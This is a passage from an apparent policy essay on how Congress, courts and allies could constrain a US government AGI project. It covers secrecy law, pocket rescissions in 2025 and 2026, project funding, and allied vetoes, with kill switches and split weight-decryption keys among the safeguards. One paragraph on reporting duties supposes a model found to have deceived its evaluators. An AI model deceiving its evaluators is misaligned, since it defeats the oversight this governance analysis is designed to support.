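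The state secrets privilege applies in litigation and does not in itself entitle the executive branch to refuse a congressional committee's request. But it could defeat a lawsuit by an engineer fired for refusing to carry out an unlawful training run, if the case depended on what the model could do. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge examine the evidence privately. It would have to mention the privilege by name, because the Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) that a surveillance law with a similar procedure left the privilege intact, partly because the law never mentioned it.

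### Whether the government can classify private AI research

Executive Order 13526 allows the government to classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company that trains models for the project under contract would therefore have to keep its work secret. If a company paid for its own research and used no government secrets, a president could not classify the results merely because they were dangerous. A 1951 law lets the government impose secrecy on some patent applications, but an AI company can avoid that by not applying for a patent. Export controls can limit what the company shares with foreigners.

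Mark and Scher think classifying private AI research would take new legislation, and suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a template. The main obstacle to such a law would be the First Amendment. A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not model weights. If they are right, Congress could more easily stop a company from releasing a dangerous model than stop its scientists from publishing how they trained it.

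The Restricted Data rules have been seriously tested in this way once, in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because thousands of people in many countries already work on it.

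Such a law could also weaken congressional oversight. Committees can now learn much about frontier AI from company reports, outside researchers and the press. If Congress made frontier AI research secret without giving its own committees a right to see it, the president would control information that had been public.

### Theft, leaks and what the committees need to know

Secrecy can prevent a rival from catching up. Mark and Scher write that physicists in the United States withheld a measurement in 1940 showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. An AI developer has even more to lose from theft. A spy who copied an AGI model's weights would have the finished system without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards.

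A president could also reasonably worry about giving Congress the test results. A report that a model can break into power networks might reveal which networks are vulnerable, and each office that receives it gives a foreign intelligence service another target. Some members might leak it for political advantage. These are good reasons for secure reading rooms, small numbers of cleared staff and penalties for careless handling.

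They are weaker reasons for keeping the committees uninformed. The Manhattan Project withheld its purpose from nearly all of Congress, but that did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. Secrecy can also hide mistakes, as it did with the bomber report. In an AGI project, managers under pressure to beat a rival might dismiss a warning that an informed outsider would take seriously.

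Clause 6 could require the project to send test results, reports of serious incidents and any staff dissent to every committee member and a few named technical aides. The weights and training code could stay inside the project, because committees do not need them to judge whether a model is safe to deploy. The president's constitutional objection would be strongest for the details of a military operation in progress, so the charter could allow a short delay in reporting those. A finding that the model had deceived its evaluators would not qualify for the delay, because it concerns the system Congress is paying for rather than a plan that an enemy could disrupt.

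## The pocket rescissions of 2025 and 2026: whether Congress can control the project's money

Under clause 7 of the example charter, Congress funds the project one year at a time and only for listed purposes. Even a committee that knows little about a secret project can refuse to fund it. A president could defeat clause 7 by paying for the project with money Congress never granted for it, or by keeping the project running while withholding the money Congress meant for its overseers.

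### The rules on spending

Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." An appropriation normally sets an amount, a purpose and a period, often one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). Before the period ends, the agency must obligate the money, which means committing it to a particular person or purpose, for example by signing a contract. Any money it has not obligated by then expires.

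The Antideficiency Act applies these limits to individual officials. They may not spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or sign a contract before Congress provides the money. A knowing violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although prosecutors appear never to have brought such a case. A separate law makes the officials who certify payments personally liable for illegal ones. A finance officer would therefore have good reason to refuse if the director wanted to pay for a forbidden training run.

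The Act's exception for emergencies that threaten human life or property keeps air traffic controllers at work during government shutdowns. If Congress let the project's funding lapse, a president could claim the same exception for staff who run an AI system that defends the power grid.

### Train v. City of New York and the Impoundment Control Act

The opposite problem, impoundment, reached the Supreme Court in *Train v. City of New York* (1975). In 1972 Congress had overridden President Nixon's veto of a law that provided up to $11 billion over two years for sewage treatment, and Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot only $5 billion. New York City sued, and the Court ruled unanimously that the agency had to allot the full amount. It found no sign that Congress had given the executive a "seemingly limitless power to withhold funds."

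*Train* is weaker support for Congress than its defenders sometimes suggest, because the Court interpreted one statute and the government did not claim a constitutional right to ignore it.

Congress had meanwhile passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets a president withhold money in two ways. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that a deferral is a temporary delay for limited reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency, and may not last beyond the fiscal year. A rescission is a permanent cancellation. A president may propose one for any reason, including a policy disagreement, but only Congress can approve it.

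To propose a rescission, the president sends Congress a special message. The budget office may then withhold the money for 45 days while the House and Senate consider a bill, which Senate opponents cannot filibuster. If Congress passes the bill, the funding is canceled. If it rejects the bill or does nothing, the president must release the money. The 45 days do not include long recesses, so the period can last much longer than six weeks.

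This procedure can work well for a president whose party controls Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*, Congress largely agreed to the rescissions Trump requested in May 2025. Those cuts ended the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's funding.

In a pocket rescission, the president sends the message so late that the money expires before the 45 days are over. The administration argues that the Act permits this because it does not expressly forbid it. The text gives this argument some support, since Congress set a year-end limit for deferrals but not for rescissions. Eloise Pasachoff, a Georgetown law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), counters that the requirement to make the money available unless Congress approves its cancellation "admits no exceptions." Her reading fits better with a law that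 Congress wrote to stop impoundments, because the administration's reading would let a president cancel almost any unspent one-year appropriation by waiting until late August.

### The foreign aid that lapsed in 2025

Early in his second term, Trump paused foreign aid for 90 days, and nonprofit groups and contractors sued. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place Judge Amir Ali's order to pay about $2 billion for work already done. In August, a D.C. Circuit panel that included Judge Katsas ruled that aid recipients could not sue to enforce the Impoundment Control Act or turn a dispute about statutes into a constitutional claim. The panel then amended its opinion, which left the groups another legal route.

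On August 28, Trump proposed 15 rescissions worth $4.9 billion, including $3.2 billion for development, $838 million for peacekeeping and $520 million for the United Nations. The money was due to expire in less than five weeks. The proposal did not reach the Senate until September 8, so GAO, Congress's auditor, calculated that Congress's time to consider it would run until October 23, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Pocket Rescissions and the Power of the Purse*.

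Ali ruled that the government had to spend about $4 billion of the money by September 30 unless Congress passed a law cancelling it. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend his order, but the Supreme Court suspended it on September 26, apparently by six votes to three. In an unsigned order, the Court said the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act barred the suit. CBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump withhold $4 billion in foreign aid* reported that the majority also thought the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the aid groups. The Court said its order was preliminary, but the money expired four days later.

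Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the president's only injury was having to carry out spending decisions he disliked. She called that "just the price of living under a Constitution" that gives those decisions to Congress, as quoted in JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid*.

The administration argued that only the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may sue to enforce the Act. That would make a late pocket rescission almost impossible to stop, because the comptroller general must notify Congress and then wait 25 days of session before suing. GAO has also sued only once, in 1975. Government lawyers could also use *Bowsher v. Synar* to argue that an official whom Congress can remove may not sue to enforce the law.

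### The $810 million of September 2026

Trump repeated the maneuver on September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House in recess until after the elections. This time he proposed cancelling about $810 million, mostly for domestic programs. About $567 million was for refugee resettlement, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump's spending cancellations* (2026). Another $56.1 million was for housing counseling, out of the $57.5 million Congress had provided for that program.

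GAO responded on September 29 in decision B-338788, concluding that a president "may not force the expiration of budget authority" that Congress has enacted and not rescinded. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and judged legality by which party held the White House, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Republicans had complained of bias before, when GAO found in 2020 that Trump had broken the Act by withholding aid to Ukraine, then in 2021 cleared President Biden's pause in border wall spending as a lawful delay. But GAO had also rejected pocket rescissions in 2018, when there was no such dispute. Its opinions do not bind the executive branch.

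Senate Democrats failed to pass a bill to stop the cancellations. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, defended them, arguing that Congress would not cut wasteful programs itself. Other Republicans objected, including Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, and Senator Mike Rounds. Rounds called the tactic "almost the same thing" as a line-item veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1998.

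Three groups of plaintiffs sued before the money expired. Seven states, including California and Michigan, filed in San Francisco. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reported that an association of education grant recipients sued in Washington over $24.9 million for the children of migrant workers. The National Urban League and nine other nonprofits sued over the housing money, which they said the administration had cancelled to punish them for their views on race.

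In the housing case, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the September 30 deadline for about $56 million. She was "hesitant" to let the money expire before hearing both sides, Miller reports in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*, but she did not decide whether the government had to spend it. The government replied that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress. As of early December, none of the suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether the 2026 cancellations were legal.

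The new cases will test how broadly the 2025 order applies, since the president cannot easily claim that housing advice affects foreign affairs. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, the government told the Supreme Court in 2025 that the Act created a dialogue between Congress and the president, then sent its next proposal while the House was away. The Act also provides that it does not affect anyone's claims in a lawsuit over an impoundment. An AGI safety board would be a harder case than housing advice, because a president would describe nearly everything about the project as a matter of national security.

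Democratic control of Congress from January makes new limits more likely. The House could also authorize its own lawsuit. But a president who can no longer persuade Congress to cancel spending has more reason to cancel it alone, and Trump can veto a bill that forbids pocket rescissions. Congress would have more bargaining power if it put the ban in a spending bill that the administration needed. A bipartisan Senate stopgap in August 2026 did not include the ban.

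The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that the administration often ignored the 2026 limits that appeared only in committee reports or had no means of enforcement.

### A constitutional power to withhold money

The pocket rescissions rely on a reading of the Impoundment Control Act. Mark Paoletta, now general counsel of the White House budget office, went much further in a September 2024 essay, arguing that the power to impound comes from the president's "conclusive and preclusive" authority, the phrase Roberts used for exclusive powers in the immunity ruling. If he is right, Congress cannot require a president to spend, even by amending the Act.

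Paoletta built the argument by combining that ruling's passages on executive power, the duty to execute the laws and exclusive powers. Goldsmith called this a "muddled mishmash" in *The President's Favorite Decision*. He does not think the passages together establish a general power to defy a statute that orders the president to spend money, though he warned that the administration's view would matter more than his for the time being.

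Paoletta's argument does not explain why having some exclusive powers would give the president a power over spending. William Rehnquist addressed this step in 1969, when he was a Justice Department lawyer under Nixon. He accepted that spending money is an executive job, but argued that carrying out any law is too, and that a duty to execute the laws cannot include a freedom not to execute them. He concluded that a broad constitutional power to impound was "supported by neither reason nor precedent."

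Defenders of impoundment point out that Congress often passes its spending in a few enormous bills, which a president must accept or reject whole, and that circumstances can change afterward. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson held back $50,000 for gunboats on the Mississippi because the Louisiana Purchase had made them less urgent. An AGI project might save billions by waiting for a better chip. But the law Jefferson was carrying out gave him discretion, and the Impoundment Control Act already allows delays that save money.

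Rehnquist thought a president might still be able to refuse an order from Congress to spend money if it interfered with the president's authority as commander in chief or over foreign affairs. A president would therefore have the strongest claim against a law that required the armed forces to buy an AI weapon the president considered dangerous. Refusing to pay safety inspectors would be much harder to justify.

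### How the Manhattan Project was funded

The first federal grant for work on a chain reaction, in 1940, was $6,000. President Franklin Roosevelt paid for some of the early research from emergency funds that Congress had left to his discretion. In December 1942 he approved a plan that itemized $500 million in spending, and by the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion. Oak Ridge accounted for $1.2 billion of that, the Hanford plant in Washington State for $390 million, and Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, for only $74 million.

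Most of the Manhattan Project's money came from Army accounts such as "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production." Congress had put huge lump sums into these accounts for the war, and the bomb was arguably within their purpose. The project also received resources that never appeared as spending. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent it 14,700 tons of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge.

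Roosevelt did not have to defy Congress, because Congress had described its purposes so broadly, and that could happen again. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes appropriations law as accepting very broad grants of authority to the executive and often escaping judicial review. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum. If clause 7 granted $50 billion for "artificial intelligence," the president could spend all of it on weapons and none on testing. To prevent that, the statute itself would have to list the purposes and the sum for each.

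### Paying for a project outside yearly appropriations

A president whose request Congress refused, or who wanted to spend more than clause 7 allowed, could look for money or computing power elsewhere.

| Source | How it could support the project | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classified budgets | Most members vote for a total without reading the secret details | The money must still serve a purpose Congress approved |
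| Transfers | The Pentagon moves money from other programs | A yearly cap, and a ban on items Congress has refused |
| Revolving funds | The project sells AI services to agencies and reuses the fees | A statute must let it keep the fees |
| Company shares | The government collects dividends or sells stock | The proceeds go to the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise |
| Gifts | Donors give money or equipment | The department needs statutory authority to accept them |
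| Companies' own computing power | A developer trains the model on its own machines, at little or no charge | Few limits if the company agrees in writing to work without pay |

Classified budgets are the closest successor to the Manhattan Project's accounts. Congress provided $76.5 billion for the main intelligence program in fiscal 2024, but little more than that total is public. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer had no standing to demand the CIA's accounts.

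Trump has used transfers and gifts openly. During the October 2025 shutdown, the Pentagon paid troops with about $8 billion that Congress had provided for research, and accepted $130 million from a private donor toward their salaries. Critics argued that both steps were illegal, but few people would sue to stop soldiers from being paid. In 2019, the Defense Department moved $2.5 billion to build part of the border wall. The Supreme Court let construction continue because environmental groups probably had no right to enforce the transfer law. In 2025, it gave much the same reason for letting foreign aid expire. Private plaintiffs may therefore struggle to enforce clause 7 whether the president spends too much or too little.

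The House might do better. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that the House had standing to argue that spending on the border wall violated the Appropriations Clause, because the clause lets each chamber block spending by withholding its consent. The Supreme Court vacated the decision after the Biden administration stopped building the wall, so the ruling's reasoning is useful but not binding.

Free computing power would be the hardest source for Congress to control. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI services to federal agencies for $1, and companies have pledged far more to the Genesis Mission. A developer that wanted the president's goodwill could train a government model in its own data centers at almost no cost to the Treasury. Congress could count donated computing toward the project's spending cap at its market price. If clause 7 set that cap at $50 billion, a donation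 of computing worth $10 billion would leave the project $40 billion to spend in cash.

Congress can also give up its yearly control. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau receives its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without a yearly vote. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld this funding by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law authorizing spending from an identified source for stated purposes. Under that definition, an appropriation does not have to expire each year.

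That ruling could help or harm the charter. Congress could give the safety board permanent funding that did not depend on yearly appropriations. But it could also give the whole project a permanent income, for example from a tax on chips, and a later Congress would have to pass a new law, probably over a veto, to cut it off. The Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations might not prevent this, because government lawyers have long read it as covering the upkeep of troops rather than the purchase of weapons.

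Permanent funding also depends on an agency head who is willing to request it. In 2025 the leadership of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) declined to request more money, on a legal theory that nearly closed the agency. In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funds, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported that two other judges had reached similar conclusions. Payments to a safety board should therefore be automatic, so that they do not depend on a request from a chair the president can replace.

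### A $50 billion project and a $200 million board

Suppose Congress grants $50 billion for the project and $200 million for its safety board, both for one fiscal year. The budget office normally releases money in installments. It sends the project $12.5 billion each quarter and the board nothing, saying it is reviewing the board's plans. The board keeps its members and its legal power to halt a training run, but it cannot hire testers or rent computers, so it has no evidence to justify a halt.

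On August 20 the president formally proposes cancelling the $200 million. Even if Congress takes no recess, the 45 days last until October 4. The $200 million expires on September 30, and by then the project has spent its $50 billion. The president has withheld only 0.4% of the total, too little to attract much attention in a budget fight, and the project has gone a year without independent tests.

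The withholding was probably illegal from the first quarter, because dislike of oversight is not a permitted reason for a deferral. GAO could have reported it in the winter, which would have left time to sue, but by August it would be too late. A testing company with a signed contract could demand payment, but one still waiting for a contract would face the government's argument from the foreign aid case that the Impoundment Control Act bars its claim. The charter could counter that argument by giving such companies an express right to sue and stating that the Act does not bar their claims.

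Congress could also make the board's money available until spent. A late rescission message would then only delay the money, because the president would have to release it when the 45 days ended. Releasing the full $200 million on October 1 would also help, because the board could then sign its testing contracts that autumn, and a rescission proposal cannot withhold money an agency has already obligated.

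The strongest protection would be a charter provision barring the project from using its quarterly $12.5 billion until the board has received its $50 million. Every dollar the president withheld from the board would then freeze $250 for the project, and an official who spent the frozen money would violate the Antideficiency Act. The president could object that Congress was using the budget to control military decisions. But unlike the lapse clause for dismissals, this condition does not penalize the use of a power the Supreme Court has recognized as the president's own, and the president could satisfy it by paying the board. As with the lapse clause, the charter should exempt the cost of guarding the model's weights.

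## The Quebec Agreement: whether allies can hold a president to a joint project's terms

Clause 8 of the example charter lets allied governments that contribute to the project refuse certain uses of its systems. A president can dismiss a safety board or withhold its budget, but can't do either to an allied government. Britain had a similar right over the atomic bomb for a little over four years, until it gave the right up in 1948.

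### Britain's right to refuse

By 1943 Britain's research on the atomic bomb had fallen behind the Manhattan Project, and American officials had stopped sharing most of their results. Prime Minister Winston Churchill wanted British scientists back in the joint effort. On August 19 he and President Franklin Roosevelt signed a short agreement in Quebec on "Tube Alloys," the British code name for the work.

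In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, reproduced by Atomic Archive), the United States and Britain promised never to use the weapon against each other, or against anyone else "without each other's consent." Churchill left the president to decide what share of any commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Roosevelt did not tell Congress about the agreement.

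The committee met at the Pentagon on July 4, 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test. In *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Bundy and Makins (1945) recorded that Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's agreement to using the bomb against Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Truman in Berlin. Both governments wanted to use the bomb, so the episode does not show what Truman would have done if Britain had refused.

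### How the promise came apart

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently misfiled by someone who thought "tube alloys" had to do with ships.

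Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada in November 1945. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes the dispute that followed. Britain wanted help building a plutonium reactor. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant anything more.

Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

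The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of Britain's consent right in May 1947, and Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper pressed the administration to end it. Britain gave up the right in January 1948 as part of a wider deal. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) told the committee that British negotiators had orders not to ship "a single pound" of their uranium stockpile, but then agreed to give up most of it. The United States also got, for two years, all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo. In return, Britain got a limited exchange of information, which Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor."

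The deal took the form of committee minutes, and the State Department's lawyers thought it did not need Senate approval. According to the *1952 FRUS Staff Study*, a government paper, the minutes voided most earlier atomic agreements and did not mention use of the bomb.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, after Truman's remarks at a press conference suggested he might use the atomic bomb in the Korean War. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* (Jessup and Arneson, 1950) records Truman's assurance that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because writing a man's word down did not make it any better.

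The next day, Truman's advisers had him replace the promise with a milder public statement that he hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

Secrecy helped Roosevelt make his promise quickly, but it left few people in Washington who knew about it or felt bound by it after he died. Clause 8 would avoid this problem because Congress would have debated it and passed it as law. But openness alone would not protect an allied veto. Legislators were the strongest opponents of Britain's veto, and a modern Congress might refuse to pass clause 8 or soon repeal it.

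### What makes an international promise binding in the United States

American law recognizes three main kinds of international agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. A congressional-executive agreement needs only an ordinary law passed by both houses, which is how the United States approved its current trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. A president makes a sole executive agreement, such as the Quebec Agreement, without congressional approval. Since 1972, a statute has required the executive branch to send Congress the text of its international agreements, though secret ones go only to the foreign affairs committees.

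All three can bind the United States under international law, but American judges may be unable to enforce them. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, argued that the police had violated a treaty by not telling him he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

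In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither the international ruling nor Bush's order bound Texas. Judges can enforce a treaty only if it is self-executing, meaning it was written to take effect as domestic law, or if Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. Texas executed Medellín that August. The United States had already withdrawn from the protocol that let the international court hear such disputes.

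Allies would therefore be safer with a consent right in the project's statutory charter than with a treaty alone. A statute is domestic law from the start, and a president could not repeal it by leaving the related agreement. But Congress could repeal it, and American courts follow a later statute when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

An ally would still have trouble suing. In 1999 Germany asked the Supreme Court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, because the International Court of Justice had ordered a delay. The justices refused, partly because the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity from such a suit. The charter could waive that immunity and name the governments that may sue, but judges might leave a dispute between allies to diplomats.

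### Whether Congress may require a foreign government's consent

A president would argue that clause 8 puts part of the command of the armed forces under foreign control. Congress does sometimes make a federal decision depend on someone outside the federal government. The interior secretary, for example, can approve certain tribal casinos only if the state's governor agrees, and an appeals court upheld this rule in *Confederated Tribes of Siletz Indians v. United States* (1997). But no court has approved a similar rule for a military decision.

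Congress would have a better case if it banned the listed uses outright and made allied consent an exception to the ban. Clause 8 would then rest on the same authority as clause 1, with the same weakness in wartime. The president could also ask Congress to lift the ban, so no foreign government would have the final decision. The charter should state that the ban remains in force if a court strikes down the exception.

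### Withdrawal and the NATO statute

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the case raised a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for courts to intervene because Congress had not formally opposed Carter.

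In December 2023 Congress formally opposed withdrawal from NATO, the alliance between the United States, Canada and most of Europe, before any president had attempted it. The annual defense law it passed that month forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars spending money on a withdrawal.

The constitutional objection to laws restricting withdrawal from treaties is that the president alone has the power to withdraw. The Justice Department took this position in 2020 over the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the administration gave notice of withdrawal, but the first Trump administration gave notice without waiting. Congress's defenders answer that the Constitution doesn't assign this power to anyone, and that Congress ended the country's treaties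 with France by statute in 1798.

Congress has the better argument, because a president who ignored the NATO law would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three positions. A court would also find it harder to call the dispute a political question, because the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an early round of the Jerusalem passport case, that judges can decide whether a statute on foreign affairs is constitutional. No court appears to have tested the NATO law yet. The law also does not stop a president from remaining in the alliance while refusing to defend its members, and a president could similarly remain in an AGI agreement and ignore its terms.

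Presidents have met little legal resistance when leaving other agreements. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. Congress's 1948 resolution on joining the World Health Organization allowed withdrawal on a year's notice if the United States had paid its dues for the current year. The United States left without paying what the organization said it owed. In January 2026, Trump ordered the government out of 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

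### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought has looked to Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Comsat managed, for a more durable arrangement. According to its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. For matters such as budgets and launches, this extra share fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

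The 1964 terms were temporary, and the United States accepted a cap of 40% when permanent ones took effect in 1973. That precedent is encouraging for allies, but satellites were becoming less exclusively American by then. Forethought notes that if American dominance in AI grows, the United States may be less willing to accept such terms.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty, presented as a work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Deploying an AI model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade five allies,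 and any four could stop a deployment.

These voting rules would still work only if the US government chose to obey them, so the draft adds physical safeguards in case the government tries to take over the project.

### Data centers, keys and kill switches

Half of the project's computing power would be on other founders' territory, where an ally could cut the electricity or send police to the building without an American judge's approval. This would be a better check on training than on use, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips at once. A finished model can run on far fewer, so the American half would probably be enough to run it.

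The draft also calls for encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, if engineers can make this work. One way is to split the decryption key with a method that cryptographers have used since 1979. The method hides the key in a curve that any six points determine, and gives each of the nine founders one point. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it.

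However, the weights have to be in usable form while the model runs, so once six founders had unlocked a model for a permitted use, whoever controlled the machines might be able to copy it. The arrangement would therefore need secure hardware that outsiders could inspect. American engineers could also use what they had learned to train another model.

Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches at the data centers. A switch could stop an unauthorized run quickly, but soldiers who held the building might eventually disable it. A hacker or a hostile ally could also use one to shut down a system protecting power grids.

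Britain and the United States have shared physical control of a weapon before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. British crews operated the missiles, American officers controlled the warheads, and a launch needed keys from both. No president could have fired a Thor without British help, however an American court ruled on the agreement. But the United States had plenty of other missiles, so a president had little reason to try to launch a Thor alone. If an ally held a key to the only AGI system, the key would matter more, and the ally would face more pressure to give it up.

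### Chip-making equipment and shared staff

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chips or equipment from a project that Washington tried to run alone. It accepts that such threats are far outside current politics but thinks governments might act differently if they expected AGI soon.

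This leverage works slowly, because a ban on new machines would not affect chips already in American data centers. The ban might prevent the project's next expansion but not the use of an existing model. ASML also depends on the United States, since it makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Allies would have the most influence before the project had bought its chips, so that is when they should insist on clause 8 and on where the data centers go.

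Joining the project could reduce allies' leverage. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that outside countries could restrain a government's AGI project by threatening war or cutting off chip-making components. If a consortium included the whole supply chain, fewer outside countries could do this, and its members would depend more on internal rules that a president might break.

Shared staff would give allies information about the project and a way to resume work alone. An allied engineer inside the project could report an unauthorized training run to a government that the president does not control. The president could respond by cutting off the engineer's access, as happened to the British in 1946. But the British scientists took home much of what they had learned in the Manhattan Project, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. An ally with trained staff but too few chips would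 find it harder to build AGI alone than Britain found it to build the bomb.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government is now seeking a broader and weaker agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of dangerous hands. Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

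The compact has no agreed text yet, and its stated aims do not include a right to veto another government's use of AI. The G20 is unlikely to produce such a right because it works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. G20 statements are also political promises that American courts do not enforce. The compact might help clause 8 most by providing independent checks. If Congress wrote the compact's standards into the charter and admitted experts from Britain's AI Security Institute, allies would have their own evidence when the project asked for their consent.

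### Deference, leaks and delay

Even a well-protected veto is worth little if allies are afraid to use it. Britain leases its submarine-launched nuclear missiles from a stock it shares with the United States, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defense. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. A president could threaten any of these countries with tariffs or the loss of protection if it refused consent.

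Allies do not always defer, though. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory to attack Libya. Britain let the planes fly from its bases, but they had to take a much longer route. A president would find it harder to pressure several allies into consenting than one, particularly if the allies voted together, as the European countries did in the Intelsat negotiations.

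Sharing the project would also give spies more targets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos as a member of the British mission. Forethought lists weaker information security among the main drawbacks of an international project, along with a bureaucracy that might make poor decisions or fall behind a rival. Excluding allies would not have kept spies out of the Manhattan Project, since two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union. But a foreign data center adds buildings, staff and networks to protect. Allies could judge most proposed uses from test results, without each receiving a complete copy of the weights.

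Delay is harder to avoid, since six governments could not hold a serious debate during a cyberattack. The charter could let its emergency waiver cover allied consent too, and give allies 48 hours to answer other urgent requests. It could also lower the number of approvals needed once the deadline passed, as Intelsat did. Allies could reasonably ask for much longer to consider a first deployment of the strongest model.
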